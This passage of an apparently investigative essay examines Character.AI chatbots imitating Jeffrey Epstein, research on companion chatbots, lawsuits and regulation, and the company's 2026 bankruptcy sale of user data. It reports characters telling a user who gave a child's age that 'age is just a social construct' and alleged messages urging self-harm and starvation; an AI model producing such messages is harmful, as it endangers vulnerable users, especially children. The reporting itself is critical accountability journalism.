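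*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one of the few controlled experiments, in which researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. The companion made no overall difference to loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against the idea that every companion chatbot is addictive or isolating.

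The experiment is much less informative about rare, severe injuries. If a companion seriously harmed one user in 500, and about half of the participants (91 people) were in the chatbot group, there would be an 83% chance that nobody in that group would be harmed. On a service with 20 million users, the same rate would mean 40,000 people harmed. The experiment also didn't test what happens when a character pressures a child for sex, and such a trial would be unethical.

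Surveys give mixed results. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being, particularly if they used them intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. Yet more intensive chatbot use in general was associated with higher well-being. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which users of AI companions reported higher well-being, most clearly among the lonely. Unhappy people may seek out AI companions, the companions may make some people unhappier, or both. A survey at a single point in time can't show which explanation is right.

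Studies of young people show more about who likes chatbots than about how chatbots affect them. *I am here for you* (2025) found that a chatbot that talks like a caring friend appealed particularly to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. In *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, younger participants were more emotionally vulnerable, used chatbots more often and took more comfort from them. But loneliness did not predict how often people used chatbots or how comforting they found them.

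In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, the Post reported. A third of those who used them had discussed something important with a chatbot instead of a person. Michael Robb, Common Sense Media's head researcher, said most children still spent far more time with real friends.

If vulnerable adolescents are more drawn to a friendly chatbot, an abusive character that begins with praise and sympathy may reach the children least able to resist it. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. Radesky bases her concern on research on online sexual exploitation, which can leave children with intense shame and sexualized behavior. She argues that people should take grooming by a chatbot as seriously. R's shame fits her argument. Still, a human abuser can meet a child, blackmail her and share her pictures, so grooming by a chatbot and grooming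 by a person are unlikely to be equally harmful in every case.

### The survivors' objection

Gabrielle Shaw of the National Association for People Abused in Childhood objects to chatbots of real abusers even if no child uses them. She said they mock the crimes and retraumatize survivors, and can make abuse seem normal and abusers glamorous. RadarOnline also quotes her as saying they risk "silencing the people who already find it hardest to speak".

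Seigfried-Spellar also worried that the characters Futurism showed her could make abuse seem normal to users. A child who got used to romanticized abuse might not recognize it from a real adult, she said, and an offender might feel encouraged or practice his technique. A report co-written by Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, also warns that role-play about child abuse and rape risks making them seem normal (summarized in Durham University, 2026).

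These warnings come from people who know the field, but they are not measurements of harm. The closest research is about child sexual abuse imagery. *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse*, by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such imagery from the internet, says that viewing it can normalize abuse and lead to further offending. A text conversation with an Epstein character might have a weaker effect, or a stronger one because the user takes part. A study could compare adult volunteers' attitudes before and after such a conversation, but none of this research did.

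The harm to survivors is easier to believe without an experiment, because Shaw works with them and describes an injury that can occur without changing anyone's views. Epstein's victims also had particular reason to fear speaking out. Reuters' *Epstein abused them. The Justice Department exposed them. Now they're under attack* (2026) reports that Marina Lacerda received threats almost as soon as she said publicly that he had abused her when she was 14. Reuters doesn't connect those threats to chatbots, but a woman who expects threats could reasonably see a game about Epstein's island as another sign that people won't take her seriously.

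Chatbots imitating victims have clearly hurt people close to those victims. Lawyers for Sewell's mother said they were "horrified" by the characters imitating him, which used his picture and in one case offered calls in his voice, Fortune reported. *'A gut punch'* (Carroll, 2024) reports that users created characters imitating both Brianna Ghey and her mother. An Epstein character imitates the perpetrator, which may hurt people in a different way. The coverage quotes no survivor who had come across one.

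Nobody seems to have surveyed the people who use these characters. A common defense of the characters is that most users treat them as dark jokes. The titles from March support this to some extent, especially the one Barrientos quotes with a nonsense phrase from a children's meme, though titles only show what creators were thinking. Some users may have had other motives. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that thousands of people have used chatbots of real murderers and connects these chatbots to "dark fandom", in which people are fascinated by killers or admire them. Epstein may attract a few such admirers too.

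If most users were joking, they would be less likely to learn to approve of abuse, but that would answer only part of Shaw's objection. A survivor who heard about a character could still be hurt by people finding the abuse funny. Because each character had only a few thousand interactions, many survivors probably learned of them from the news.

Calling the chatbots a joke is also a poor defense when the users are children. A meme title can attract a child who doesn't know what Epstein did. R was bored and looking for a game when she opened her chats, but that didn't protect her from what the characters wrote.

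## Who is legally responsible, and what the bankruptcy changed

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on an Epstein character. Responsibility could lie with the user who wrote the character, the company whose model generated its replies, or the company's founders and investors. The case against the company is the strongest, but most private lawsuits require an injured person, and nobody has identified a child whom an Epstein character harmed.

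### The user who wrote the character

In England and Wales, an adult commits a crime by intentionally sending a sexual message to a child under 16 for sexual gratification, unless the adult reasonably believes the child is 16 or older. When a man types the message himself, the same person writes the words, has the motive and knows the child's age.

When a character sends the same message, no single person has all three. The creator may have written two lines of description months earlier and never known the child existed. The model generated the words, but it has no sexual motive and a court can't punish it. The company's staff probably never saw the conversation.

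A creator who published a character to get pictures from children would be easier to prosecute, because the messages would be part of a person's plan. The reporting on the Epstein characters shows no sign of such a plan. Their creators probably broke Character.AI's rule on impersonation, but they faced little legal risk from the people they imitated. Defamation law doesn't protect the dead, and Maxwell would have to persuade a court that readers mistook role-play for fact.

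### The company and Section 230

American websites usually defend themselves with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It stops courts from treating a site as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory restaurant review, the restaurant can sue the user but generally not the site. The site loses this protection if it helped to create the information.

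A user wrote an Epstein character's title, definition and opening message, while the company's model wrote its replies. In its lawsuit against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General argues that Section 230 doesn't cover the replies because they are the company's "own language outputs". The company designed the model, trained it and controlled its filters.

The company could argue that the model only continues a story that users began, but this would be a weak defense of the "social construct" remark unless the creator had put something similar in the character's definition. Epstein's name alone doesn't determine what a character should tell a child, and the company could have trained its model to drop the role when a child gives her age.

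Section 230 gives the company a much better defense for the opening messages that minors could still read after the under-18 chat ban, since users wrote them. This is odd, because opening messages are easier to moderate than replies.

### Fiction and the First Amendment

The First Amendment, which limits the US government's power to restrict speech, protects much unpleasant fiction. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. A state that banned role-play about Epstein's island would have to explain how the role-play differs from those games.

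States have more power to restrict children's access to sexual material. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with a large share of sexual content harmful to minors. A law that kept children out of sexual role-play would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than one that banned Epstein as a subject.

Both cases concerned material that people had made. A language model has no opinions and no constitutional rights, so a company defending the model's output has to rely on its own rights or those of its users. Character.AI tried this in the lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III.

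### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia, Sewell's mother, sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, but Judge Anne Conway allowed most of it to proceed on 21 May 2025.

A judge deciding such a request assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would justify a lawsuit. Conway therefore did not find that the chatbots had caused Sewell's death. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the model's output was speech because, in her view, the defendants had not adequately explained why words strung together by a language model should count.

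Conway also ruled on *product liability*, the area of law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective goods, such as a car with bad brakes. Courts have been reluctant to apply it to ideas, so a reader who follows bad advice in a book usually can't sue the publisher over a defective product. Conway allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

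Under that distinction, a family could sue because the app failed to check a child's age, or because it continued a sexual scene after the child stated their age, but not merely because it let people role-play with Epstein. Some cases would be hard to classify. "Age is just a social construct" is an idea, but the app's failure to detect that it was sending this to a child could be a design defect. The family would also have to prove that the defect injured their child.

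The ruling did not settle how Section 230 applies to chatbots, because the company had not relied on it in asking for dismissal.

### The founders and Google

Conway also let claims against Google go forward. Garcia argued that Google had contributed to the technology and knowingly helped Character.AI, which could make Google liable much as the supplier of a faulty part can be liable for harm caused by a car. This theory requires real involvement in the product. Ordinary investors face much less risk, since shareholders generally lose no more than they invested.

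Kentucky later sued Character.AI and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, but not Google. The state argues that the founders knew the risks because Google had declined to release their earlier chatbots over safety concerns. In a 2023 interview, Shazeer said that large companies worried about "launching products that can say anything" and that a startup could move faster.

The interview supports the claim that the founders knowingly took a risk Google had refused to take. It is less useful in a case about "Bestie Epstein", because both men had returned to Google more than a year before TBIJ tested that character. The founders could be responsible for the original design, but the people running the company in 2025 decided how to moderate the platform.

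The defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, for an amount that Harrison Dupré reports was not disclosed. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had contributed to Sewell's death, or how much responsibility Google bore. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Another family could cite that ruling, but it would not bind other judges.

### Kentucky's lawsuit

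Kentucky filed its suit on 8 January 2026, the day after news of the settlement. The state's consumer protection law lets the attorney general seek penalties for unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that a particular child was injured. This kind of law probably fits the Epstein characters better than any other already applied to Character.AI.

The state mainly argues that the company promised safety it did not provide. By January 2024 the company had said on its website that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". It also promised not to allow sexual exploitation of minors or "impersonation of any kind". In December 2024, according to the complaint, it announced changes meant to limit minors to characters its safety team had reviewed.

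The last promise is particularly awkward for the company because minors could reportedly still read the opening messages of Epstein characters after the chat ban. A parent who read the announcement would reasonably have expected reviewers to keep such characters out.

The company could reply that a rule against impersonation sets out how users should behave and doesn't guarantee that all of them will obey. That is a fair answer if the company misses one character, but less convincing after repeated warnings about characters with the same name. Even so, Kentucky's published complaint doesn't mention Epstein, and no court has decided whether the company deceived anyone.

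The state makes five claims. Besides deception, it accuses the company of exploiting children's data, violating a new state data protection law, violating privacy and unjustly enriching itself. It wants a court order to change the company's practices, $2,000 for each willful violation of the consumer protection law, and the profits the company made from the alleged conduct.

Kentucky at first blacked out parts of the complaint because they drew on documents the company had marked confidential, but it made more of the complaint public in October 2026. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reports that the new details include allegations that chatbots encouraged self-harm, starvation and suicide. In one exchange, a character allegedly insulted a user who was worried about their weight and urged them to stop eating.

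These allegations remain unproven. Oberoi (2026) notes in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that the circumstances of the conversations are unclear and that the state does not give the ages of the users in the examples, though it alleges that some were children. Oberoi tried to get similar replies in October and couldn't, but the company had changed its safeguards since 2025, so the failed attempt is weak evidence about whether the conversations took place.

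The most relevant example for the Epstein case is a March 2025 complaint to the company's help center, in which a user reported that a character had told them to kill themselves. Kentucky alleges that the company sent an automated reply promising to look into it. If the state can prove a pattern of such replies, the company will find it harder to argue that it acted promptly once it knew of a problem.

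### California's law on companion chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, after TBIJ's test but before Futurism's. It covers chatbots that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. A company must tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide, which includes referring users to a crisis service.

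The law adds duties toward users the company knows are minors. The company must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

Hosting an Epstein character doesn't in itself breach any of these duties. The reply that age is a social construct is an excuse an abuser might use, but it doesn't directly tell a child to do anything sexual. The person who received it in March 2026 was probably a reporter using an adult's account, so the company may not have "known" it was dealing with a minor, even though the user gave a child's age in the chat. Whether giving an age in the chat counts as knowledge is an important question for a court, because if it doesn't, a company could avoid the duty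 by ignoring what users write.

The law more plausibly applies to the images that minors could reportedly generate from the island scene, though it covers only sexually explicit images, and Barrientos described restrained figures, not sexual acts. A person can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but again only if the violation injured them.

### The Online Safety Act in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content or content harmful to children, and to take proportionate steps against it. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

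Parliament wrote the Act mainly for sites where people share material with each other. In November 2024, after the discovery of chatbots imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, Ofcom explained that the Act also covers chatbots that users create and make available to others. The Act applies to these chatbots' replies because they count as user-generated content, whereas American plaintiffs want courts to treat a character's replies as the company's own words.

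To judge whether a bot's message is illegal, the Act also requires a service to consider the conduct and state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the bot. For an Epstein character, that person could be the character's creator or someone at the company, and perhaps neither intended a sexual conversation with a child. A message that would be criminal if a person sent it could therefore fall outside the Act's definition of illegal content.

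Another gap is that the Act's age-check rule does not cover text-only pornography. Services that allow other pornography must use highly effective age checks to keep children away from it. A sexual text conversation with a character would have to fall under the broader duty to assess and reduce other serious risks to children.

Character.AI's best defense in Britain would be that it had assessed the risks and moderated its characters. That defense would be weakened because people kept finding characters with obvious names after journalists had pointed out others. If its risk assessment ignored characters based on known abusers, or if it had no plan for finding new ones, it probably failed in its duties, though outsiders can't be sure without seeing the assessment.

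In February 2026 the British government announced plans to extend the duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. This would mainly affect services whose chatbots talk to one person at a time and share nothing between users. It would matter less for the Epstein characters, because the Act already covered chatbots that users had created and shared, as these were.

### The federal inquiry and bills

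The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered Character Technologies and six other companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited harm to children. The commission used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The order did not require Character Technologies to remove any characters.

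Senators have proposed stronger rules. The AI LEAD Act, proposed in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective ones. This would make the part of Conway's ruling most favorable to families national law. The GUARD Act, proposed the following month, would bar minors from AI companions and require age verification. It would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it solicits minors for sexually explicit conduct.

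The GUARD Act would fit the Epstein characters better than California's law does, because its phrase "recklessly ignoring" could cover a company that had received several warnings. A prosecutor would still have to show that the character solicited sexual conduct, and flirting or asking for secrets might not qualify. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the next Congress convenes in January 2027.

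### The Chapter 11 filing

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, four days after Reuters reported Kentucky's newly public allegations. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts or the sale of its business. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

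The company's more basic problem was its losses, which were $8 million to $9 million a month according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Lawsuits and settlements added to its costs, but the published figures don't show by how much. There is no evidence that the Epstein coverage affected its finances.

Disney was the first bidder. A year earlier, it had accused Character.AI of hosting sexually exploitative versions of Disney characters. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), a court notice that Character.AI published, dates Disney's bid to 13 October, the day after the bankruptcy filing. The two companies had signed a related agreement on 18 September, so they had evidently prepared at least part of the deal before the filing.

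Disney won its part of the auction with a $20 million bid. It gets a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the company's technology, but not the app or the chat histories. It also gets "certain Company claims", according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Buying claims in a bankruptcy usually gives the buyer the right to sue over them or to prevent anyone else from doing so.

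### The bid for the app and the chats

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid for the rest. Its name seems to be a joke about the characters' prose, in which people often smirk and feel pangs. Someone registered the company in Delaware on 13 November, and Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder the next day.

It first offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on some of the company's debts. It would have collected a $350,000 fee if another bidder had won, as Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Such fees are common in bankruptcy auctions because they compensate the first bidder for the work of setting a price that others can beat.

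Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure would expose the backer's investment strategy. In late November, Judge Brendan Shannon approved the bidder to make the opening offer only on condition that Character.AI name those behind the bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

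Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. It would get the brand, the website and apps, the AI models, and the data of the users who move to the new owner. Its bid and Disney's total about $52 million, roughly equal to six months of Character.AI's losses.

Along with the chats, the buyer was getting a service that people still used, so the price does not show what the chats alone were worth. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) cites a statement by North Carolina's attorney general that the company reported 12 million current users, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on the service. An audience of that size could explain the bid even if the buyer had no plan to sell the conversations.

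### The states' objection

Forty attorneys general told the court in October that they wanted privacy and safety conditions in any sale. On 23 November, a coalition of 42 formally objected to the proposed terms. Their main complaints, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), were that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honor requests to delete data, and could pass the data to a new owner without telling anyone.

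The data came from more than 21 million American accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It included IP addresses, which can indicate a user's rough location, and risk scores for users the company had flagged. Someone with all of this data could learn that a particular user had discussed suicide or sex and would have a good chance of identifying them.

The states also objected that bidders had received information about the company's safety failures that the court, the states and users had not. The only employee the buyer would have to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer, although the company had told the court that the buyer had no ties to Character.AI. This gave the judge good reason to ask who the buyer was. It doesn't prove that the sale was improper, because a buyer facing so many legal questions has an obvious reason to want the lawyer who knows them.

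Part of the dispute is about Character.AI's privacy policy, which told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". When a bankrupt company has promised not to pass on personal data, US bankruptcy law lets it sell the data only if the sale is consistent with that promise or the court approves it after a review. In that review, an independent expert called a *consumer privacy ombudsman* advises the court, and the judge must consider whether the sale would break other laws.

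Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases disagreed and asked for an ombudsman on 27 October. Three days later, the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require one. By the end of November the court had ordered the appointment, according to North Carolina's attorney general.

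The company's position is reasonable up to a point, because users who want to keep their accounts after a change of owner need the new owner to have their data. Transferring data for that purpose is different from selling conversations to an advertiser. Under the opening terms, though, users had to rely on the buyer's goodwill not to do the latter. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the company's privacy promises would end when the sale closed, unless the judge imposed new duties.

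### The children's chats

On 2 December, nine days after the states objected, Character.AI announced that no accounts of users under 18, or associated data, would go to Smirks and Pangs. It also denied that the deal was "a sale of user data to a data buyer". The exclusion at least partly meets one of the states' main demands. Some headlines about the sale of children's chats described the opening bid and are now out of date.

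The promise depends on how the company identifies an under-18 user. A child who signed up with an adult's date of birth may count as an adult. A girl who was 15 when she used the site in 2023 would now be 18, and her account might move to the buyer with everything she wrote as a child. The states want the court to protect chats that users wrote as minors, which would include hers.

Removing accounts also doesn't remove what a model has learned from them. Kentucky alleges that the company used people's conversations to improve its model without their consent. Jones (2026) argued in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court should pause the sale of both the data and the models until it knows how the company built them. The company is losing more than $8 million a month, so a pause could leave less money for its creditors. But a court will find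 it much harder to undo the transfer once several companies have copies of a model.

The company did not announce what it would do with the data minors left behind. Deleting it would protect their privacy but could destroy the best evidence about children's contact with Epstein characters. The court could order the company to keep a sealed copy for investigators and delete the rest, which seems better than selling the chats or erasing them all.

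### Old claims and new owners

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. People who say the company injured them have to seek payment through the bankruptcy court, usually alongside other creditors and by a deadline. If parents discover next year that their child once talked with an Epstein character, the deadline may have passed or little money may be left.

The halt has an exception for governments enforcing public safety and consumer laws, so Kentucky can probably continue its case, obtain an order against the company and ask a judge to set a penalty. It can't collect that penalty outside the bankruptcy process. The halt also doesn't normally protect other defendants, so Kentucky could keep suing Shazeer and De Freitas.

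Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. In general, this means that people with claims against the old company must seek payment from the sale proceeds, not from the buyer. This encourages higher bids, because buyers don't want to pay for an app and then for its past lawsuits. The new owner would still be responsible for its own conduct, including if a character encouraged a child to accept abuse after the sale.

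The safety measures are less secure. The under-18 chat ban was voluntary, so the buyer could reverse it unless the judge makes it a condition of the sale or a law requires it. California's law would apply to the new owner, but it doesn't forbid minors from chatting with characters. Character.AI's announcement described the buyer as committed to its "high safety and privacy standards", but that statement of intent gives parents little to enforce.

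The site was still running in early December 2026. Judge Shannon had not approved either sale and had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. If he approves them, the company expects to complete both around 31 December. Users' characters would move to the new owner with the platform, including any Epstein characters that moderators had not found.
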